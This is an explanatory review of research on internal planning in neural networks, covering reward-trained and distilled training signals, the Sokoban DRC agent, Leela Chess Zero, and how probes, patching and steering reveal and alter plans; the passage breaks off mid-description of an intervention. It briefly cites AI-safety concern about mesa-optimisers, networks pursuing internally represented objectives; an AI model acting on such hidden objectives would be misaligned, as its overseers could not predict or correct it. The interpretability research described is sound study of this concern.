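# Internal planning and look-ahead in reward-trained and supervised neural networks

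## Training signals, planning, and how to look for it inside a network

Internal planning means that a neural network works out possible future actions inside the network before it acts. Programmers write the search procedure of a conventional chess engine and can log which moves it examines. They don't write such a procedure into a neural network. Instead, training adjusts the network's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs are good. To learn how the network picks a move, researchers have to work backwards from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

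Researchers have focused mostly on two networks. One is an agent that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, from reward. The other is the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The Leela network they studied learned from labels, which were the results of another network's search, rather than by reinforcement learning. A third network learned chess from the evaluations of another engine, Stockfish, and plays at grandmaster level, but researchers have tested it mainly through its play. Some of the interest in these networks comes from AI safety, where people worry about mesa-optimisers, trained networks that themselves search over options according to an objective represented inside them.

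### What a policy network learns from

A policy network assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built the game-playing program AlphaZero around one. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for every move, plus a value that estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Training methods differ in what they use to correct those probabilities.

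In training by reward, the network acts, and what follows decides whether that action becomes more likely. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a Sokoban agent with a standard rule of this family, a policy gradient. When the network has sampled action a in situation s, its parameters move in the direction

(g − v) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The return g is the sum of rewards from that moment on, usually with later rewards discounted, and v is the network's prior estimate of that sum. The difference g − v is the advantage. The update makes the action more likely if the return was higher than estimated and less likely if it was lower. The agent is model-free, which means its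 designers give it neither a model of how the environment responds nor a component for learning one.

Behavioural cloning needs an expert and no reward. The data hold the action a* that the expert took in each situation, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −log π(a* | s)

which reaches zero only when the network gives the expert's action all the probability. The resulting step is the policy-gradient step with the expert's action in place of the sampled one and the advantage fixed at 1, so on paper the two methods are close relatives. The difference is in the information. A clone gets the expert's judgement in every position and never finds out how its own choices would have turned out.

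Search distillation replaces the expert with a search program, in the cases here usually Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Some such program has to be selective, because K options at each of N decisions make K^N possible sequences, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, point out. MCTS grows a tree of positions from the current one through repeated simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree, at every step preferring moves that have scored well so far or that have had few visits. In the commonest version it picks the move with the highest value of

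r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c · √(log n(s) / n(s, a))

where r is the total result of earlier simulations through that move, n counts visits and c sets the appetite for neglected moves. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it and estimates its worth, originally by playing random moves to the end of the game. It then passes the estimate back to every move along the path. AlphaZero uses its network twice in this process: the move probabilities steer the walk towards plausible moves, and the value output replaces the random games. When the simulations run out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

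The visit counts carry more than the final choice, and search distillation makes use of that. With n(s, a) visits to move a out of n(s) in total, the loss is

L = −Σ (n(s, a) / n(s)) · log π(a | s)

summed over all the moves.

In this example, a search visits a position's three legal moves, A, B and C, 600, 150 and 50 times, and the network currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table compares the training signal from each method. The "push" is the change in each move's score before the learning rate scales that change. The score is the raw number that the network converts into a probability. In the reward row, the network expected a return of 0.2, tries move B and wins, for a return of 1 and an advantage of 0.8.

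| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in the search | 600 | 150 | 50 |
| Network's current probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Search distillation: target | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Search distillation: push | +0.25 | −0.1125 | −0.1375 |
| Cloning the chosen move: target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning the chosen move: push | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Reward, after trying B and winning: push | −0.40 | +0.56 | −0.16 |

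Reward training has no target. It adjusts the probability of B, the move that the network tried, and the probabilities of A and C shift only because the total must add up to one. If the game had gone badly, C's probability would have risen a little even though C was never tried. A single win with B also doesn't show that A was the better move. The network can learn that only by trying A on other occasions and accumulating results.

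There is no sharp boundary between cloning and distillation. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the general formula, which raises each visit count to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then normalises. When τ is 1, the target is the one in the table. When τ is 0.5, the target sharpens to about 0.935, 0.058 and 0.006, and as τ approaches zero, it approaches 1, 0, 0.

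AlphaZero also combines reward-based and supervised training. Its loss is (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a penalty on large parameters, where z is the result of the game and π is here the vector of search probabilities. The value output v learns to predict the result, while the move probabilities p learn to match π, so the policy part of the loss is search distillation. The whole loop is still reinforcement learning, as Silver and colleagues describe it.

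*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) shows how much a network can learn from search in Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges. One network was trained on the moves MCTS chose and another on its visit proportions. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the second played roughly 50 points better on the Elo scale of playing strength, presumably because its mistakes fell where the search rated moves almost equally. After three more batches of 100,000 positions, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, even though the search ran 10,000 simulations per move and the network ran none. The score doesn't show whether the network's layers had come to do something like the search or it had learned to recognise good moves without doing so.

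### Heuristics, look-ahead, planning and search

Suppose a chess player's queen can take an undefended rook, but taking it allows checkmate in reply. A heuristic such as "take undefended pieces" judges the position from its present features. It may be an excellent rule in general but can still lose this game. In look-ahead, an internal representation of a later action or state, here the mating reply, helps determine the present choice. Internal planning is more demanding because the network must form a possible sequence of actions, evaluate where it leads and act on the result. If the network also works through a different sequence, such as a quiet defensive move and its aftermath, and compares the two, it is carrying out internal search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied look-ahead along a single line of play and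 did not test whether the network, Leela, compares several.

Real systems combine planning with heuristics. MCTS is a clear case of planning, yet it relies on a quick judgement of each new position it reaches. Finding heuristics in a network is therefore not evidence against planning, and researchers have to check whether the network does anything besides apply them.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into conditions that an experiment can check. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it

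1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. acts under their influence.

Many definitions of planning in reinforcement learning also require an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond. That would exclude model-free agents regardless of what happens inside them. Bush and colleagues dropped this requirement and ask only that the agent predict consequences in some way. Their definition is close to the one Kuperwajs and colleagues use for humans, who plan by simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and choosing the one with the highest expected value.

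Evaluation is probably the hardest of the three to establish. Showing that a trace of a later move affects the present one supports influence and is partial evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show whether the network evaluated the plan's outcome. Research on language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, tends not to test for evaluation. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require an internal representation of a planned word that causes the model to produce the word later and also shapes the text before it, as when a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. A model could meet that standard without comparing possible words, so "planning" in that literature is a weaker claim than in the Sokoban work.

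### Why good play does not settle the matter

Guez and colleagues argued for judging planning by its effects. They questioned whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to emulate a planner almost perfectly, just because of how it works inside. They instead looked at whether a network generalised to new situations, learned from little data and improved with extra computation time, as a planner should. This approach is reasonable for building a good agent, but less useful for predicting what the agent will do in unfamiliar situations, because a large set of heuristics can match a planning procedure on every test position and still differ from it on a new one.

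Strong play alone is weak evidence of planning because a network can hold many heuristics, and heuristics can be very good. Improvement with extra computation seems to be stronger evidence, since one might expect a network that only matches patterns to gain nothing from it.

But extra computation helps any procedure that proceeds by steps. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, to compute prefix sums, meaning whether the number of ones up to each place in a string of bits is odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, the networks got only 25% to 35% right on 40-bit strings with nine to eleven repetitions, but above 90% with more. The answer settled from the beginning of the string towards the end, much as a simple loop would produce it. Longer strings take more steps, but the task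 involves no actions and no consequences to predict.

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with people. In the two-step task that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, a first choice usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another, where a second choice may earn money. Someone who plans with a model of the task should respond differently to a reward that followed the less common transition, while a model-free learner repeats choices that led to a reward. People's choices look like a mixture of the two. Later researchers showed that a sophisticated enough model-free learner can produce the same pattern of choices as a planner, and that a planner with mistaken assumptions about the task can look model-free.

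Bad play doesn't show that a network lacks look-ahead, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found positions in which Leela's look-ahead operates normally and the network still outputs the wrong move.

### Reading a network's activations

Researchers looking for planning inside a network usually start with a linear probe. They record the network's activations in many situations, label each situation with a fact of interest, such as a move the agent later made, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. For each possible label k, the probe computes a score w_k · g, where g is the vector of activations and w_k is a vector of learned weights, and it predicts the label with the highest score. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

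A probe can also score well because the probe itself learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured this effect by assigning random labels to words, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe that identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy also scored 71.2% on the random labels. We can therefore conclude rather little from the 97.2% alone, and need to look at the 26-point gap between the two scores.

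As a baseline, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. This is a sensible precaution because Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that even random features retain a good deal of decodable information. Bush and colleagues used a different baseline, training probes on the raw picture of the board to see how much of a future plan a probe could infer from the puzzle alone. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a probe's failure shows only that a weighted sum cannot recover the property at that place in the network.

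Even a well-controlled probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, but this wouldn't count as planning. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) concludes more generally that probing cannot establish whether a network needs a property for its task. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing how the output changes.

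### Changing them

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in a controlled way, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the output changes, the activation carried information that the network used to produce its output.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probing can suggest a model has a plan even when patching shows that the probed information has little effect on its output. They had language models complete rhyming couplets and probed the activations at the line break. In the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the probes could identify the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that called for a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, but Qwen3-32B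 and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote.

Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), explain that inserting an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. In their example, corrupting any one of three components (the word embeddings, an attention head and a later neuron) breaks the behaviour, but only the neuron can restore it on its own.

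Ablation instead removes a component, by setting its activation to zero or to an average, and measures the damage. Zero may be an abnormal value for that activation, so the network can fail for reasons unrelated to the component's normal function. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) collects evidence that results depend on the replacement value and on how one measures the output. The obvious check is to remove an unrelated component of similar size and compare the damage.

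Steering adds a vector to a network's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It combines well with probes. Bush and colleagues add the probe's vector w_k for a future action and check whether the agent changes course accordingly, using randomly initialised probes of similar magnitude as a control. If the agent behaves as expected under the altered plan, that is much better evidence than mere disruption, because far more interventions make a network play badly than make it carry out a particular different plan.

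Hanna and Ameisen both removed and amplified features in the "accountant" example. When they set the features for the planned word to zero, models that had correctly written "an" did so less often. When they multiplied the same features by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely. Amplifying random features didn't produce this improvement, although removing random features occasionally hurt performance.

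Any of these interventions can mislead. A patch can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and a backup component can hide the effect of removing an important one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore looks for several results that agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on examples that weren't used to find it.

### Two questions

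It is unclear whether the training signal determines if planning arises at all. There is a decent argument that reward should favour it. As Anthony and colleagues observe, ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the network to discover plans as well as generalise them, whereas a network that imitates a search is given the search's conclusions. But search distillation might also favour planning, because each label condenses hundreds or thousands of simulated continuations, and a network that looked ahead might well match such labels better than one that did not. Neither argument establishes which method is easier for a network to learn. Comparing the Sokoban agent with Leela's network does not settle the question either, because the Sokoban agent is recurrent and computes for several rounds before each action, while Leela's network processes its input in a single pass through a fixed stack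 of layers. They also play different games, so a difference in what researchers find inside them need not come from the training signal.

Methods proven on one kind of network may not work on the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of this field, lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem. Transformers are the architecture behind Leela's network and today's language models. Sokoban and chess may also have been lucky choices. Unlike most networks, both of these networks have a separate place in their activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew roughly where to look for a future move.

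## A reward-trained Sokoban agent that behaves as if it plans

Sokoban is a puzzle game from early-1980s Japan in which a warehouse keeper has to push boxes onto marked target squares. The keeper moves one square at a time on a grid and pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square beyond is free. The keeper cannot pull boxes, so mistakes are often permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. If no target lies along that wall, the player has already lost the level, even if other boxes can still be moved.

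Researchers often use Sokoban to test planning because a push that looks useful can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious. Bush and colleagues note that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. But this result concerns boards of every size, and the agents in this section learned on small ones, where good heuristics might be enough.

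Guez and colleagues generated levels with four boxes in an 8×8 area surrounded by wall. Their agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. It trained on 900,000 "unfiltered" levels. For harder tests, the researchers kept only levels that a trained network had failed ten times. They used a small version of the agent, with its memory wiped at every step, to select the medium set, and a full-sized agent to select the hard set. The medium levels were therefore chosen because an agent failed them when it couldn't carry its work over from one move to the next, which makes them more likely to show a benefit from extra computation.

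### How the agent computes a move

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The main version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs three ticks per action.

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into a 10×10 grid with 32 numbers for each square. The encoder is convolutional: it computes each square's numbers from a small patch of the picture, using the same weights everywhere.
2. Three recurrent convolutional layers (ConvLSTMs) process the grid in turn. Each has a memory with the same layout, so every square of the board has its own 32 memory numbers in every layer.
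3. The network goes through all three layers three times, with the same weights each time. Each pass is a tick. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick.
4. After the third tick, ordinary fully connected layers combine the whole grid into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

At each tick, a layer updates its memory c and produces an output h:

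c_new = f · c_old + i · u

h = o · tanh(c_new)

Here u is the candidate content for the layer's memory. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it passes on. The layer computes u and the gates from the encoded board, its own last output and the output of the layer below. The memory carries over from one move to the next, so the agent can continue a computation while it walks around.

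With three layers and three ticks, the network does nine rounds of computation per move. Each layer processes 3×3 patches, so detailed information travels only one square per round. The network also gives every square a much less detailed summary of the whole board, made from averages and maximums.

The agent is model-free and has no search tree, so if it plans, it must have learned to do so from reward. But its architecture suits the game because the rules of Sokoban are local and the agent's memory has the same shape as the board.

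### The evidence from 2019

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with agents with built-in planning mechanisms. I2A learns a model of the environment and feeds simulated sequences of moves, here 15 steps long, into its policy. ATreeC arranges its computation as a tree of future actions. VIN imitates value iteration, a planning algorithm that repeatedly updates each state's value using the values of neighboring states. The table shows the share of unseen unfiltered levels each agent solved.

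| Agent | Built-in planning structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, non-recurrent) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned model, imagined sequences | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid-shaped memory | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Tree of future actions | 1% | 57% |
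| VIN | Value iteration | 12% | 56% |

It is hard to attribute the DRC's impressive lead to planning, because a plain convolutional network with no memory or planning structure also beat all three specialised planners. The ranking mostly shows which architectures learn Sokoban well under this kind of training. The comparison was also slightly uneven, since the researchers tuned the DRC's settings on Sokoban, and I2A had reached 90% in earlier work under different conditions.

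Explicit search still solved more of the hard levels. Levin Tree Search, guided by a small DRC, solved 94% of them in 10 hours. A DRC with nine layers and one tick, trained on medium levels, solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

Guez and colleagues tested how well the agents learned from little data by training some on only 10,000 or 1,000 levels, repeating each many times. With 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels. The gap for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, was 33.5 points. The larger network also generalised better when the researchers trained the same two networks to imitate an expert, without reward, so its advantage doesn't depend on reward and may simply come from a more suitable architecture.

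Agents trained on levels with four boxes were then tested on levels with up to seven. At seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5, while I2A had lost 34 in earlier work. Both a planner and a network with good local heuristics should cope with extra boxes. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so a rule such as "don't push a box into an empty corner" works for a fifth box as well as for the first four.

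The most suggestive result came when the researchers forced the agent to take up to ten actions with no effect at the start of a level, so that the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. With these extra steps, DRC agents solved about 5 percentage points more of the medium levels. The LSTM without a grid-shaped memory did not improve, so recurrence alone does not produce the effect.

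Waiting gives an agent time to plan, but it also lets information spread further across the board. Detailed information travels roughly nine squares in nine rounds, and a route around the walls of an 8×8 area can be much longer than that. An agent might use the extra rounds to work out which squares it can reach, or which are dangerous for a box, without considering a sequence of actions. Extra rounds also effectively deepen the network, which could help it describe the present board in more detail.

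Bush and colleagues later found that two agents can benefit differently from the same amount of extra computation. They trained one agent with nine layers and one tick, and another with one layer and nine ticks. Five waiting steps give each agent 45 more rounds of computation. With these, the nine-layer agent solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels, and the one-layer agent only 0.8%. The gain depends on what the network has learned to do with the extra time, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

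### Retraining the agent

Guez and colleagues released their levels but not their trained agents, so other researchers could not study the agents' internals. Five years later, a team at the research organisation FAR AI trained and published its own DRC(3,3) to provide a small, open network for studying mesa-optimisers. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) describes this agent, which has 1.29 million parameters and was trained for 2 billion steps. It solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 42.8% of hard ones. A ResNet with more than twice as many parameters solved 97.9% and 26.2%.

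The researchers made the agent wait by repeatedly showing it the first observation and letting its memory update without carrying out any action. With six waiting steps, its success rate on 50,000 medium levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3%, and more steps brought no further gain. The agent solved 6.87% of the levels only when it waited six steps, but it solved 2.23% only when it didn't wait.

In one level, the agent without waiting steps pushed one box a square to the right and then went to deal with another, but by then it could no longer get a third box to its target. After six waiting steps, it started with a different box and solved the level. Across the levels it solved only after waiting, the agent placed the first three boxes later than it had without waiting, and the fourth earlier. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent is greedy by default and that this may be sensible.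 The agent loses 0.1 points per step in their version of the game, so it could score higher on average by hurrying and occasionally ruining a level.

One would expect a planner with more time to be less greedy, but a network that was slowly detecting dangerous squares would also stop making bad early pushes once it had finished detecting them.

The researchers then solved each level with A*, a search program that explores promising sequences of moves first. Levels that the agent solved only after more waiting tended to have longer optimal solutions. The waiting required was only weakly related to the number of positions A* had to examine, a rough measure of how much searching a level takes. The agent may search with different heuristics from those the researchers gave A*. Or it may not search at all, and instead extend a single route, or spread some other information, a little further in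 each round.

Another of their results is evidence against a special role for recurrence. They compared saved copies of the DRC and the ResNet from different points in training. Copies with equal success on unfiltered levels were also about equally good on medium and hard ones. The DRC was better overall, but it had no extra advantage on harder levels. One would expect such an advantage if repeated computation gave the DRC a kind of planning that the ResNet lacked, so perhaps both networks plan or neither needs to.

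### Pacing

The retrained agent sometimes starts a level by walking in a circle back to where it began, without touching a box. The researchers call this "pacing". The agent loses points for every step, but it loses only 0.6 points for six extra steps and earns 10 for finishing a level, so pacing is worthwhile if it lets the agent finish a level it would otherwise fail.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles, just as they were about to begin, with the same number of waiting steps. In 82% of cases, no new cycle started for an equally long period afterwards. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical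 solution.

So the agent usually doesn't need the walking if it gets the computation anyway. This doesn't yet show that training encouraged the habit. The agent might walk back and forth only because its activations have not settled, and that would also stop if the network had time to settle first.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an expanded version of the work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested whether training rewards pacing. They trained new agents for 800 million steps with an extra action that did nothing. The penalty for a move was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for doing nothing was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the agent. If agents pace to gain time, they should switch to standing still when the penalty for doing so is smaller, without delaying more overall.

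The smaller the penalty for doing nothing, the more often agents chose it, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still remained roughly constant. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that most cycles are deliberate and a small fraction accidental. They describe the agents' success rates, which ranged from 60% to 70%, as similar, but that difference is about twice the gain from waiting, so the agents may have differed in more than how they delayed.

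The experiment is good evidence that reward shapes how the agent delays, but weaker evidence about what the agent computes during the delay, because reward would encourage a delay for any useful computation. DRC(1,1) also paces, and waiting steps remove about 60% of its early cycles.

### Larger puzzles

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried the agent on boards much larger than those it had trained on. The full network cannot process these boards because its final layers require a 10×10 grid. The recurrent layers work on a grid of any size, so the researchers kept those and replaced the final layers with a simpler readout. A probe at each square predicted the next action, and a weighted combination of these predictions determined the move. The researchers fitted the combination on 3,000 ordinary levels and did not retrain the recurrent layers.

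On a collection of levels designed for people, the modified agent solved 64 of the 484 levels larger than 10×10 in both dimensions (13%), 38 of the 203 larger in one dimension, and 221 of the 486 within the original size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels, and one required 128 waiting steps. A table of memorised positions could not do this. Local heuristics could do some of it, for the same reason that they could handle additional boxes, but it is harder to see how they would solve a level that takes so much computation before the first move.

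If the agent was planning, its failures show that its method had limits that a textbook planning algorithm doesn't have. The researchers built levels in which the agent had to push boxes along a single zigzag corridor, a task that is long but involves almost no choice. The agent solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onwards, however long it waited. A general procedure for extending a route would have solved the larger levels by taking more rounds. In another level, the agent kept trying to put two boxes onto the same target.

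### From behaviour to internals

By 2024, researchers had an agent that did better with extra time, took extra time when none was provided, and solved some puzzles well beyond its training. Planning would explain this behaviour, but so would a network that gradually improves a map of safe squares and useful pushes, then follows the map one move at a time. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, FAR AI's summary of the first version of its work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) called the agent's behaviour planning but described the details of the internal process as mysterious. They invited others to study the open network.

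The two explanations make different predictions about the network's internals. A planning agent should represent a box's route before it begins to push, and changing that representation should change the route, whereas a map of safe squares need not contain any route. Bush and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions by decoding future moves from a DRC's memory and altering their representations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) then examined the weights that build up those representations.

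## Reading and changing the Sokoban agent's plans

To look for routes inside the network, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Its input was an 8×8 grid instead of a picture, and each square had a code for its contents, such as a wall, an empty target or a box on a target. Each layer's memory had the same 8×8 layout.

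Nobody knew how such a network would store a plan. The researchers guessed that it would attach pieces of its plan to individual squares, like arrows on a map, because in Sokoban only the agent and the boxes move, and each move changes only nearby squares.

### Arrows on squares

They defined two concepts for each square. Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never, with "never" meaning that the event won't happen before the level ends.

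Suppose a box stands two squares to the left of a target, and the agent will push it right twice and then leave it on the target. The box's square and the square between it and the target have the box push direction "right", and the target has "never". After the first push, the box's old square also changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it later.

These labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after a level ended. A probe that recovers them from earlier activations is predicting the agent's behaviour, sometimes many moves ahead.

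The 1×1 probe reads the 32 memory numbers at one square and predicts that square's class. It has 160 weights, 32 for each class. The 3×3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 levels and tested them on 1,000 others. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw board instead of the memory.

Since most squares are "never" squares, a probe could be right most of the time without finding a single arrow. The researchers therefore used macro F1. For each class, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that the probe finds. The class's score is

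F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average over the five classes. A probe that always answered "never" would get zero for all four directions, so it could not score above 0.2.

| Concept | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
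| Box push direction | 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score, because nearby walls and boxes help predict where a box can go. When the probe reads the network's memory, including them adds only 0.01 to 0.08. So most of the network's information about a square's future is stored at that square, with a little more at its neighbours. The scores are also similar across layers, which led Bush and colleagues to suspect that every layer refines the same plan.

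The raw-board baseline is easy to beat, because a probe given one square of the board can't detect boxes on other squares. But the 1×1 memory probe can't combine information from distant squares either, so if it decodes a correct arrow far from any box, the network must have already combined that information.

The "never" class shows that the probes can distinguish the squares that boxes will leave from the squares they won't. This information is closer to a route than to a map of useful pushes, which is all the network keeps under the rival explanation. Such a map could have an arrow on every square from which a push would bring a box closer to a target. The researchers also tried simpler concepts that recorded whether the agent would visit a square, or push a box off it, without the direction. Probes decoded these only slightly better, so the network seems to represent directions.

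The network doesn't seem to store an ordered list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole memory. These only modestly outperformed probes trained on the raw board. The arrows show how each box will travel, but often not which box the agent will move first. This fits the definition of a plan as a sequence of actions somewhat loosely, because each route has a sequence but the probes didn't find one for the whole level.

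### How the plans take shape

Applying the 1×1 probes to every square produces a picture of the agent's plan. The arrows usually join into paths from boxes to targets, and often show a complete solution early in the level. The picture also contains mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. Mistakes are more common in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes, especially where the agent walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans how the boxes will move and fills in the walking afterwards.

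They then watched the pictures change from tick to tick in levels that they had built to make the changes easy to see. They present five examples of each of these patterns:

- **Forward extension.** A route starts at a box and grows towards a target.
- **Backward extension.** A route starts at a target and grows towards a box. In one level, the two ends of a route met in the middle.
- **Parallel extension.** Several routes grow during the same tick. A conventional search program typically extends one position at a time, but a convolutional layer updates every square at once.
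- **Revision of impossible routes.** In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor to a target. That push would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the plan had changed to a longer route around the corridor.
- **Revision of conflicts.** In another level, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, which was the only one that the upper box could reach. By the fifth tick, the lower box had a different target.

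Computer scientists call extending plans both forward and backward bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because boxes and targets are obvious places to start. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents the research question that Bush and colleagues had studied. The agents recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings on average but missed the finding about bidirectional search.

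The researchers also changed the levels in ways the agent never saw in training. With five or six boxes, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. In five levels, they added a wall across a planned route after play began, and the plan changed to go around it in all five. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the plan switched to it in only three. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

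In one test, researchers removed the agent from the board. The network still planned routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels the plan later disappeared. This is good evidence that the network draws routes using a general procedure rather than remembering particular levels. It also suggests that the procedure doesn't need to establish that an agent can push the boxes.

All of this evidence is qualitative. The examples show what the network can do, but the researchers chose them and don't report how often each pattern occurs in ordinary levels.

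### What they measured

To measure how the agent forms plans, Bush and colleagues held it still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The macro F1 of the decoded plans rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts and at all three layers.

The score compares the decoded plan with what the agent later did, not with a correct solution, so it would also rise if the agent were gradually settling on a bad plan. But the agent solves more medium and hard levels after waiting, so at least some of the change is real improvement.

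Another test used levels with a long corridor. One box stood beside a target at the corridor's entrance, and a second box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earned an immediate reward but blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. The researchers made 80 versions at each of four corridor lengths. Without waiting, the agent solved at least half of the levels with corridors two squares long. With corridors of 14 squares, it needed three waiting steps to solve at least half.

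The decoded plans show that the agent's planned path was spreading from the far end of the corridor. In the examples with 14-square corridors, the path grew backwards from the far box, square by square. When it reached the entrance, the agent's plan for the first box changed from pushing it onto the target to pushing it out of the way. Timing alone could not show this, because a simple warning spreading from the far end would also take more time in longer corridors.

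### Making the agent take the long way

The probes might have been reading information that the network didn't use. To test this, Bush and colleagues wrote arrows into the network's memory and watched what the agent did.

In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally uses the short one. Suppose the long route begins with a push to the right. The intervention at one layer works as follows.

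1. Take the probe's vector for the box push direction "right", w_right, which has 32 numbers, and add it to the 32 memory numbers at the box's starting square.
2. Add the vector for "never", w_never, to the memory at the squares along the short route.
3. Repeat the "never" additions at every step, but stop adding "right" once the agent has pushed the box off its starting square.

In symbols, if g is the memory at a square, each addition replaces it with

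g′ = g + w_k

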